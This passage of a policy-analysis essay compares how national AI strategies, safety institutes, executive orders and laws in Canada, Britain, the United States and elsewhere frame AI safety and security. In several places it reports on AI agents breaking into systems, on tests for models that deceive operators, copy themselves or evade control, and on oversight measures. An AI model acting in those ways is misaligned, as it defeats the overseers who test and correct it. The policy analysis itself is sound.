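The communication scholar Robert Entman divided a frame into four parts: a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. If chatbots gave teenagers dangerous advice, one government's policy might describe the problem as a faulty product, blame a company that skipped its tests, and require testing by law. Another's might describe it as a gap in teenagers' knowledge, blame schools for not teaching them about AI, and fund a course. Both policies would count as addressing safety in the wide sense, but only the first would change what companies do.

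Most policy documents contain several frames at once. Zhumadilov's *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence* therefore measures the salience of each frame, which is its share of the document's total emphasis. For example, one strategy might give 60% of its emphasis to building national capacity, 25% to independence from foreign suppliers and 15% to protecting the public, while another might give them 20%, 20% and 60%. Recording only whether each frame is present would miss this difference.

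One simple way to compare them is to add up the differences between the scores and halve the total:

difference = ½ × (|60 − 20| + |25 − 20| + |15 − 60|) = 45

So 45% of the first strategy's emphasis would have to move to another frame to match the second. A salience score is relative, like a share of initiatives, so adding a long chapter on farming would lower the score for safety.

### Four clusters of strategies, and no safety theme

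The broadest published comparison is *How countries write their AI futures*, by Antoine and Chalmers (LSE Business Review, May 2026). They scored the flagship AI strategies of 56 countries, taken from x.Machina, the policy record they co-founded, on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scoring compares what the texts are about instead of counting keywords, so two strategies can score alike even if they use different words.

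They then combined the themes into two axes. "Governance orientation" is the balance between language about ethics and regulation and language about growth and innovation. "Functional emphasis" is how much a text stresses delivery, which covers growth, innovation, public services and data infrastructure. The axes overlap because growth and innovation count towards both. Because the first axis measures a balance, a strategy that discusses both ethics and growth at length could get the same score as one that hardly mentions either.

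The four clusters come from the scores on all eight themes, not from the two axes. Antoine and Chalmers name these countries in each cluster.

| Cluster | EU members named | Other countries named |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced (Ethics + Regulation), the largest | France, Germany | Canada, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Growth-oriented (Climate + Data) | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Ireland, Italy, Sweden | Australia, Bangladesh, Brazil, Colombia, Ethiopia, Moldova, United Kingdom, United States |
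| Balanced (Economic + Public) | Estonia, Greece, Lithuania | Argentina, China, India, Japan, Peru, Singapore |
| Low-salience (Ethics + Regulation) | Cyprus, Finland | Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

EU members appear in all four clusters, although the same AI Act binds them all. A strategy's emphasis is therefore a poor guide to the rules companies there must follow. China is in a cluster with India and Japan because all three governments stress the economy and public services without leaning strongly towards ethics and regulation. Antoine and Chalmers conclude that the usual division into American, European and Chinese models does not fit the texts.

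Safety is not one of the eight themes. A passage about testing advanced models would presumably raise a strategy's score for regulation or ethics, but so would a passage about copyright. The typology therefore cannot show which governments worry about losing control of AI, and France and Saudi Arabia could share a cluster despite having quite different concerns. It does show what else a typical strategy discusses, and most of the themes concern the benefits AI can bring.

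Which countries the United States resembles depends on which document is used to represent it. Antoine and Chalmers used the AI Action Plan of 2025, which falls in the growth-oriented cluster. This seems a reasonable choice because the plan is comprehensive. They say that the shorter, more targeted legislative recommendations the American government published in March 2026 would put the country elsewhere on the map. A document about legislation naturally spends more of its length on rules than a plan that also covers data and infrastructure, even if the government behind it wants few rules.

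An older study has the same problem with Canada. *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2023) rated 34 countries as high, medium or low on six attributes, according to which topics their strategies discussed. The United States was high on all six and Canada low on all six, including the management of algorithms, which covered ethics, bias, transparency and trust. But Canada's 2017 strategy was mainly about recruiting research talent, according to Global News' *In his first year as AI minister, what has Evan Solomon accomplished?* There was little reason to discuss bias in a strategy written for that purpose, so the low rating is weak evidence of how much the Canadian government cared about it.

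Denford and colleagues also concluded that Western governments, led by the United States, were focusing on the dangers of AI. Less than three years later, the United States was in the other study's growth-oriented cluster. By then the country had a new president and a new strategy, but the two studies also used different methods, so the contrast cannot show how much the government's outlook had changed.

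### Capacity-building comes first

Zhumadilov's study is better suited to finding a safety frame because it does not start from a fixed list of themes. It uses language models to extract combinations of problem, cause, judgement and remedy from every available national AI strategy from 2017 to 2026, in the original languages, and people then check the results. If many governments had written about advanced AI as a danger in its own right, this method could detect that frame, whereas a list of eight themes would divide it between ethics and regulation.

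In the preliminary findings, strategies usually combine several frames, and the mixtures fall into a few recurring patterns. The most common pattern emphasises capacity-building, in which the problem is typically that a country lacks something, such as skilled people or computing power, and the remedy is to build it. Frames about sovereignty and dependence on foreign technology appear mainly in the strategies of lower-income countries and middle powers.

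Zhumadilov relates the scores to each country's income, region, type of political regime and AI capacity. These could be hard to separate because rich countries tend to have more AI researchers and data centres, and many of them are European democracies. A frame that is common among rich countries could therefore reflect any of the four traits. Few of the 86 countries would help distinguish between these explanations, as a poor country with a lot of AI capacity would.

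A smaller study had similar findings. In *Charting the AI Landscape*, Radu (2026) analysed the strategies of 25 countries on eight dimensions, including ethics and regulation. Three groups of priorities dominated: research and computing capacity, incentives for businesses to use AI, and standards and local hardware. Radu describes the overall outlook as "pro-innovation". Standards can include safety standards, but governments' approaches to standards differed mainly in whether they wanted to lead in setting them or defer to existing international ones.

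### Fear of AI and fear of falling behind

Scores for emphasis do not show how a text tries to persuade its readers. In *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) analyse 22 strategies from 21 European countries as narratives. The strategies date from September 2017 to February 2020, before ChatGPT was released.

One study found three narratives in national AI strategies. In the first, governments describe good AI as serving people and bad AI as displacing them or invading their privacy. The second ties AI to national identity and daily life. The German strategy promotes "AI made in Germany" as a mark of quality, and the Czech one points out that a Czech writer coined the word "robot". The third creates a sense of urgency by contrasting hopes and fears about AI.

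The fear in these texts is often not about the technology. The Belgian government wrote that AI could free people to spend more time on family and creativity, but that Belgium was "at risk of falling behind" other countries. The problem there is too little AI, and the remedy is investment. In a safety document, "risk" would typically refer to something AI systems do. Bucher and colleagues also measured positive and negative language with software that scores individual words, but such software cannot easily distinguish these two kinds of risk.

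They acknowledge that their interpretation of emotion in the texts is partly subjective. They checked it against three interviews with people who had worked on strategies and against one researcher's observation of three drafting committees. The interviews also explain why strategies are so general. One adviser described "very generic goals" and a wish to create a political mandate for later action. Others wanted to reach companies and the public as well as officials, and to calm what one called media "hysteria" about AI. A government trying to calm fears about AI has a reason to avoid dwelling on catastrophe, whatever its officials believe.

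### Canada's strategy and its safety institute

When Canada opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, commentators asked what role safety would play in the country's wider AI strategy (Tech Policy Press, *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch*, 2024). The Government of Canada answered in June 2026 with *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), also called "AI for All". Comparing the strategy with the institute's documents shows which parts of the framing differ.

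The main problem in Canada's AI strategy is slow adoption. Only 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and the government wants 60% to have adopted it by 2034. Another problem is dependence on foreign computing. The strategy also reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, but the government does not discuss whether they might be right. The figure appears in a passage on the adoption gap, which concludes that low literacy and low trust are the "binding constraints".

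The Canadian AI Safety Institute is concerned with the harm AI systems could do. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) lists disinformation, cybersecurity breaches and election interference. The institute adds fraud and systems that "may be dangerous or hinder human oversight", which is close to loss of control.

The strategy attributes slow adoption partly to people's refusal to use technologies they consider dangerous. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026) reverses the cause and effect, warning that slow adoption risks undermining public trust. Both could be true, but the first is a reason to make AI safer, while the second is a reason to get more people to use it.

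The institute's documents explain risk in terms of the technology. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers from around the time of the launch, attributes some of the risk to "the challenge of aligning increasingly capable systems with human-set objectives". It adds that nobody fully understands what these systems can do.

Canada's strategy mentions alignment in the technical sense only in a box about LawZero, a non-profit research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and never mentions loss of control over AI. When the government writes about "control", it usually means Canadian control of data centres and networks, or people's control of their personal data. It worries about the power of foreign governments and companies, which fits Zhumadilov's finding about middle powers.

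In its strategy, the Canadian government makes the moral claim that AI must work for all Canadians and that trust "is not a brake on innovation". Its fairly broad safety remedies include privacy and online safety laws, labels for AI-generated content, a certificate for trustworthy products, and work with frontier AI companies to protect critical systems from cyber and national security threats. The government also promises the institute $50 million (all sums in this comparison are in Canadian dollars) to track emerging risks, do technical research and evaluate models. It promises the same amount to help artists and other creators use AI.

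The institute's own remedies are research, testing and guidance. It began with $50 million over five years, of which $27 million went to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, for an independent programme. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the programme spent $2.4 million on 12 projects in its first year. The projects range from bias and deepfakes to loss of human control, but those Davidson picks out concern disinformation, companion chatbots and the reliability of leading models. The institute's founding documents are therefore closer to the narrow sense of safety than some of its best-publicised work is.

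The strategy is written for the general public and business, while the institute's programme documents are for specialists. The strategy opens with a heart specialist and a company that maps farmers' soil, and it draws on a consultation that received more than 11,000 submissions. CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) is open to university researchers in the humanities and social sciences, who can apply for up to $70,000 a year. It lists alignment among five priority areas and includes the question of how their work could help with mismatches between AI systems' objectives and human values.

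**Economic growth.** The strategy promises that AI adoption will raise GDP by 3%, or nearly $200 billion, and create up to 250,000 jobs. Protecting Canadians is first on its list of outcomes, but has no number or date. The institute's announcement ends with figures on jobs, patents and venture capital. The call for research proposals has no economic criterion. Potential impact on society counts for 35% of the marks, and originality, research quality, feasibility and the mix of disciplines make up the rest.

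| | General strategy, 2026 | Safety institute's documents, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Slow adoption, dependence on foreign technology | Harm from advanced AI and its misuse |
| Cause | Low trust and literacy, too little Canadian infrastructure | Powerful systems that people do not fully understand |
| Moral judgement | AI should serve all Canadians | Government should protect people from harm |
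| Remedy | Training, computing power, investment, protective laws | Research, testing, guidance |
| Audience | Public and business | Ministers, researchers, the press |
| Economic growth | The main goal, with targets | Background, or a benefit of trust |

The two differ most on the cause and least on the harms listed, since deepfakes and disinformation appear in both columns. The institute's documents also discuss adoption. The launch announcement presents trust as a way to secure "Canada's AI advantage", and the institute hopes to enable responsible adoption. These documents treat adoption as a welcome result of safety, while the strategy gives it as the reason for pursuing safety.

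The Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) states that the strategy makes security and safety "paramount". Safety is the first of the strategy's six pillars, and the government calls it the most fundamental form of trust. But the safety pillar takes up three of the 50 pages and opens with the argument that a country that protects its people can move faster.

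### Whether the document type explains the difference

The Canadian government may have a single view of AI and write about different parts of it in different documents. A national strategy has to cover farms, hospitals and schools, while a safety institute exists to study danger. The difference would then be like the one between a transport ministry's general plan and its air accident reports, which isn't evidence that the ministry has two opinions about aircraft.

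The type of document clearly matters, because safety documents differ from the general strategy even under the same minister. The 2024 announcement and the 2026 strategy come from different prime ministers, so the difference between those two alone could be due to the change of government. But Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) was prepared for Evan Solomon, the minister who later launched the strategy, and it still describes the institute's purpose as understanding the risks of the most advanced systems. It also mentions a $1 million partnership with the British institute to fund alignment research.

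The change of government may have had a smaller effect. The later of the two briefings no longer lists the difficulty of aligning AI systems as a source of risk. It opens with the promise of AI and the need for public trust, and ends by calling trust "essential for successful AI adoption and innovation". The document type cannot explain this difference, since both are briefings on the same institute. However, officials may have cut the line about alignment to save space, and two briefings are very little evidence.

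The same minister has also framed safety in several ways since the strategy appeared. In September 2026, Canada and Germany gave LawZero $300 million to develop safer AI systems, which Solomon presented as strengthening "Canada's sovereign AI capacity", according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. In October, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) announced that the two countries would share information on frontier risks and explore joint evaluations of models, and noted that Prime Minister Mark Carney had signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations. In December, days after an apparent attack on federal computer systems, Solomon gave the institute $2 million for cyber defence research and called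 for a global safety board, according to Global News's *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

Solomon linked safety to adoption in June, sovereignty in September, frontier risk in October and cyber attacks in December. The government is more likely to have adapted its message to each occasion than to have changed its outlook every few weeks. But concern about advanced AI also grew during those months, and the government may have become more worried than it was when it wrote the strategy. We cannot tell from the October statement which explanation is right, because it differs from the strategy in both date and type.

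The type of document also explains only part of what the strategy leaves out. The safety pillar covers deepfakes, privacy and bias, and the government could have added a sentence on loss of control without changing the nature of the document. It also put its support for safe frontier models in the pillar on building Canadian companies, where it calls them "strategic assets". A general strategy has to mention growth, but it does not have to treat research on safe AI as a potential export.

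Separating the effect of document type from differences between countries requires the same two types of document from at least two countries. For example, severe harm from advanced AI might get 5% of the emphasis in one country's strategy and 45% in its safety institute's documents, compared with 15% and 55% in another country. The institute's figure would be 40 percentage points higher than the strategy's in both countries, which is the effect of document type. The second country would be ten points higher in both types of document, which is better evidence of a difference in outlook. Comparing the first country's institute with the second country's strategy would wrongly make the first country appear 30 points higher.

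George Mason University has taken a step towards such a test by running a topic model on departmental and organisational plans from 38 countries separately from their national strategies. But these plans cover many subjects besides safety, and the test would need to treat safety institutes' documents as a separate category. Until somebody does this for enough countries, it is safest to compare governments using the same type of document, either national strategies or safety institutes' documents.

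## Safety framed as national security: the United Kingdom and the United States

Britain and the United States allow a fairer comparison than Canada's strategy and institute, because in each country the same body has published under more than one name. Each government opened an AI safety institute between November 2023 and early 2024 and removed "safety" from its name in 2025. The governing party had changed in both countries by then, so party politics is an obvious possible cause of any difference between what each body published under its old and new names.

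In these texts, "national security" can mean protection against people using AI to cause harm, such as by making a nerve agent or breaking into a hospital's network, which is a reason to test a model before release. It can also mean the strength a country gains from having better AI than its rivals, which is usually a reason to release a model sooner.

### The British institute's first remit

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out the British government's plans for the institute. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. Its early tests would probably cover four areas: whether models could help attackers, for example with cyber crime or weapons; whether they could harm society, including through biased outputs, loss of privacy and systemic discrimination; how well their safeguards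 worked; and whether people could lose control of them.

For that last area, the paper proposed testing whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people tried to intervene, and tracking whether AI systems could help create more powerful ones. These are mostly tests of what a misaligned system could do. In its public announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government was just as broad, promising to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. The institute therefore began with all three senses of safety in its remit.

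Ministers were using the language of security before they renamed the institute. In November 2024, the Cabinet Office's *UK and its allies must stay one step ahead* described a "new AI arms race" and announced a Laboratory for AI Security Research with £8.22 million of initial funding. The institute was one of the laboratory's partners.

### The growth plan of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, the UK government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan by the technology investor Matt Clifford and agreed to take forward all 50 of its recommendations, two of them with reservations. Two law firms published analyses of the plan. Taylor Wessing's *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025) reports that the government itself said the plan was less about safety than about productivity and cheaper public services. Hogan Lovells' *Unpacking the UK’s AI Opportunities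 Action Plan* (2025) describes a change of tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth".

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) lists leadership on AI safety through the institute among the "crucial prerequisites" for making the most of AI. The passage names no harm that the institute should prevent, so it would not count as safety under a narrow definition that requires one. But the government also made two commitments that were more substantial than the plan's tone suggests. A&O Shearman's *Government announces new AI Opportunities Action Plan* noted that the government promised to give the institute a basis in law and to consult on regulating the most powerful models.

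### How ministers explained the new name

A month later, at the Munich Security Conference, the technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gives chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the risks the institute would study. It rules out a focus on bias or freedom of speech, and it does not mention alignment or loss of control.

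Other texts from the same month show that the government was still worried about systems that escape control, though someone who read only that press release would conclude otherwise. In the speech itself, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI "could undermine human control". Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from misuse. Kyle (2025) made the same point in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. The press release was for the general public, and fraud is easier to explain to them than misalignment, but it was also the text that most people would see.

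Kyle maintained that the institute's work would not change and that the new name reflected priorities its team had "always focused on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair from the start, agreed. Their claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, which included bias and discrimination in one of the four areas for testing. But the paper described plans, and Hogarth may have been right about how the team had actually spent its time.

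The change also expanded the institute's remit into policing, while narrowing it on rights. The institute got a criminal misuse team, to be run jointly with the Home Office. One of the team's first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child abuse, a grave crime that offenders can commit without a frontier model.

### Britain's measures of October 2026

In April 2026, the technology secretary still presented AI mainly as a source of power. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall (2026) called it "the engine of economic power and hard power" and argued that Britain needed "greater control". She meant British influence over chips, companies and standards, much as the Canadian government did in its strategy. She added that safety and security were not there to stifle innovation.

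The emphasis had changed by October, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Most of the measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, concern cyber defence. They include wider use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems. Two pilots had already helped to deal with more than 1,000 such weaknesses. Officials would also prepare for serious incidents involving AI agents and consider how organisations should report near misses.

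This document describes loss of control as a danger to hospitals, utilities and other essential services, and lists it among the risks that a strengthened Cyber Security and Resilience Bill might cover. Misalignment had therefore entered British policy as a possible cause of a security incident. This framing suits an agent that hacks a database better than a system that gives subtly bad advice for years.

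In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said he wanted machines that "leave us, human beings, in charge". He told companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but he did not propose a law to stop them. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the package contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Even the duty to report incidents might fall only on the hospitals and utilities that suffered them. Her description matches the document, in which the government promises to "explore" changes to the bill and "look at" near misses.

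The money was more definite. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four items under security.

| Item | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | A laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats (£100 million); monitoring and countermeasures (£65 million) |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | Testing AI systems, research and technical standards |
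| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Finding software weaknesses with AI |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Using AI agents for cyber defence |

Together they come to £415 million, about two-thirds of the full package. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* put the total at around £600 million. OpenAI and Anthropic promised the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million more, mostly in credits for using their models.

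Only the institute's £120 million is for studying AI systems. The other £295 million mostly pays for using AI to defend against disease and hacking. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, the laboratory will start with early detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments. That work would be useful against a natural epidemic as well as one started with a chatbot's help. A coder would find it hard to decide whether the laboratory counts as an AI safety initiative, because it reduces the harm that dangerous AI could do but doesn't make any AI system safer.

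The Treasury's paragraph on the AI Security Institute does not mention alignment or loss of control either, but the institute lists alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas. Its work on autonomy includes whether systems can copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited the institute's view that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he made control of AI the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20. The first of his four "guardrails" was that humans must be able to step in when AI goes wrong. Burnham discussed safety in the narrow sense more openly than the institute's press release had in 2025.

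### From Biden's order to the American action plan

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 was about the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI, a phrase that covers all three senses of safety. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests. The dangers it covered included weapons, cyber attacks and models that evade human control through deception. It also had long passages on civil rights, workers and consumers.

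The Republican Party's 2024 platform called the order dangerous and promised AI development rooted in free speech and "human flourishing" instead, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June, his administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons.

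America's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, the plan treats winning the AI race as itself a matter of national security, so the second meaning of the term is the main one. The plan does call for research into making AI systems easier to understand and control, on the grounds that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. This is alignment research or close to it, but the plan treats unpredictability as an obstacle to using AI.

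Between the Biden and Trump administrations, the main concern about bias in American AI policy shifted from discrimination by AI systems to the systems' politics. The plan recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's risk management framework for AI. In the same month, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump barred federal agencies from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas".

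In March 2026, the White House recommended legislation to Congress. According to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), it would protect intellectual property and free speech, override state AI laws and create no new regulatory body. If enacted, its largest effect on safety in the narrow sense could be to remove the state laws that now impose duties on developers.

### Security testing returns to Washington

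Anthropic's Mythos Preview model did more to change the administration's position than any of these plans. In April 2026, Anthropic limited the model's release because it could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that this alarmed officials and led the White House to back some safety measures.

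In May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models for national security risks before release. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Companies often supplied versions with reduced safeguards so that testers could see what the models could do.

An executive order in June asked companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, but Trump cancelled the first signing because he feared it would slow American companies down. The final order rules out any compulsory licence. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that agencies would write classified benchmarks to identify models with advanced hacking skills. David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to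 Trump, expected the order to apply only to models that were a "meaningful step-change" in such skills.

The order addresses only one of Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for loss of control, capability, and the only capability it covers is hacking. A test of hacking skill does not measure whether a model tends to act against people's wishes, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but had learned to deceive its developers might not qualify for review.

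### The White House accord and "Super Intelligence"

Alignment came back in a text that Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is two pages long, one of them for signatures. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of it. Companies are to set up four layers of control:

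- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and that staff fix any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all of this.

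The accord is more explicit about safety in the narrow sense than the British press release of February 2025. However, it commits the government to nothing and gives no agency the power to enforce it, though the text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and thought that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

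On 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and are to announce by then how they will introduce controls on alignment. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

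The December statement describes alignment more narrowly than the accord does. The controls are to monitor alignment "around critical areas" so that models do not get into digital systems in unexpected ways. This fits the incidents of 2026, in which agents did this. But an AI system can be misaligned without entering anyone's network, and these controls would miss the one that learned to persuade its evaluators that wrong answers were right.

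On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, and experts have called the new term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026). The order applies the new term to everything the law already defines as AI, including chatbots for taxpayers. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the rules on security, privacy and responsible use stay the same. The order also does not change existing regulations, contracts or grants, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

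CAISI received its third name as a result, and by October it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It mostly tests current commercial models, though a reader who did not know about the order could easily think it studies superintelligent machines.

### Binding duties come from the states

None of these federal texts requires a company to make a frontier model safe. The binding duties come from state laws.

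| State law | In force | Main duties for large developers of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

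The details of the New York law come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those of the Illinois audits come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The New York duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Few companies meet that threshold, but those that do build most of the leading American models.

California's law also explicitly covers safety in the narrow sense. Developers must address catastrophic risks that include a model evading the control of its developer or user, help with weapons, and cyber attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. They must also report incidents in which a model deceives them to get around their controls. California made these requirements binding while the federal government was removing the word "safety" from the names of its institutions.

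The Trump administration has tried to stop such laws. Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework* describes a December 2025 order that set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and withhold some broadband funding from the states that passed them. Its targets include laws that force companies to disclose or report information in ways that would violate the Constitution. The California and New York laws rely on disclosure, so they could fall into this category, although a court would have to decide whether they do.

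An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the governor of Illinois still signed SB 315 seven months after this one. Congress could override all three state laws. The accord covers much the same measures as those laws, but its schedule for an external auditor is a year or more ahead of Illinois's audit requirement. A company that ignores the accord's December deadline will face embarrassment, whereas New York can fine a company that ignores the state's deadline for reporting an incident.

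### The dispute over the change of words

Kyle gave the best argument for the new vocabulary in Munich. He said the institute's staff were scientists and should not be deciding what counted as bias or discrimination, because that was a job for politicians. Experts can, however, test whether a model helps a beginner to make a toxin. One such test is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models still answered most of the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous, a finding specific enough for developers to act on.

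The argument does not justify leaving out loss of control, which can also be tested. The 2023 paper proposed measuring whether models deceive their operators or copy themselves, and the British institute still studies such questions. Bias can be measured too. The American standards agency removed "safety" from the name of its AI consortium in May 2026 but kept bias as the subject of one of its six working groups, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). Another of the six covers chemical and biological security.

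Treating safety as a security matter also makes the results harder to check. The June order provides for classified benchmarks. In September 2026, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies wrote to Trump asking him to publish the confidential framework for reviewing models. By November, CAISSI had stopped releasing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since nobody should publish a test that also shows people how to cause harm. But the public has less reason to trust official findings about a threat if outside scientists cannot examine it.

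Allies can lose access to new models as well. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* cites a report that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. The institute confirmed that nobody outside the United States had access to one Anthropic model, Mythos 5.1. British ministers then spent weeks negotiating, and by October the institute was testing the latest models again. In 2025, Kyle had presented security as something allies would share.

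Critics are right that the British institute stopped working on bias, and the government has never denied it. Kyle replied that other parts of his department were doing that work, through a competition for ways to reduce discrimination and a programme on checking AI products. If so, the number of British initiatives on safety in the wide sense would hardly have changed. But those programmes could not use the institute's technical staff or its access to unreleased models on the same terms, so frontier models were probably tested less for bias.

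Some critics made claims that the documents don't support. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* described the renamed institute as dedicated to countering cyber threats, but its work also covered weapons and human control. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) interpreted its partnership with a defence laboratory as a turn towards using frontier AI in the military, but the letter and the press release say the laboratory's role is to assess risks from AI. The criticism applies better to policy as a whole, especially in the United States, where the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 with the stated aim of "decisive military superiority".

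The other complaint is that the language of security leaves out misalignment, because it assumes an enemy. This had some merit in 2025, when the British press release listed only harms that people commit, and for the American order of June 2026. It is less true of the texts since September 2026, in which the accord mentions alignment and the British government names loss of control. The subject probably returned because of a series of incidents in which agents broke into computer systems without anyone telling them to. These were both security breaches and control failures, so officials could add them to a security policy without changing its framing. Misalignment that does not look like a break-in may take longer to get officials' attention.

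These changes of vocabulary also affect any count of initiatives. A search for "AI safety" would show a fall in both countries after 2025 that is larger than the change in what their institutes study. Because of the "Super Intelligence" order, a search for "artificial intelligence" will now miss many federal documents. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) shows that the American standards agency had retitled its main AI page by 30 September 2026, while the AI Risk Management Framework listed on it kept its old name. Researchers who compare American policy before and after the order need to search for both terms, or they will find a sudden drop in AI initiatives that never happened.

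## Safety framed as a legal duty: the European Union, South Korea and China

In the United States, the binding duties on frontier developers come from individual states, whereas the European Union and South Korea have imposed theirs across their whole territory. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. The three focus on different dangers. The EU's AI Act is mostly about harm from particular uses of AI, such as a biased recruitment tool, with separate duties for the most capable models. South Korea's law is mostly about promoting the industry. It has one safety duty meant for AI that might escape control, but when the law took effect the government said that no existing model met the conditions for it. China's binding rules are mostly about what AI systems write and show. Loss of control has become more prominent in Chinese policy since 2024, though mainly in guidance that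 carries no penalties.

### The AI Act's classes of risk

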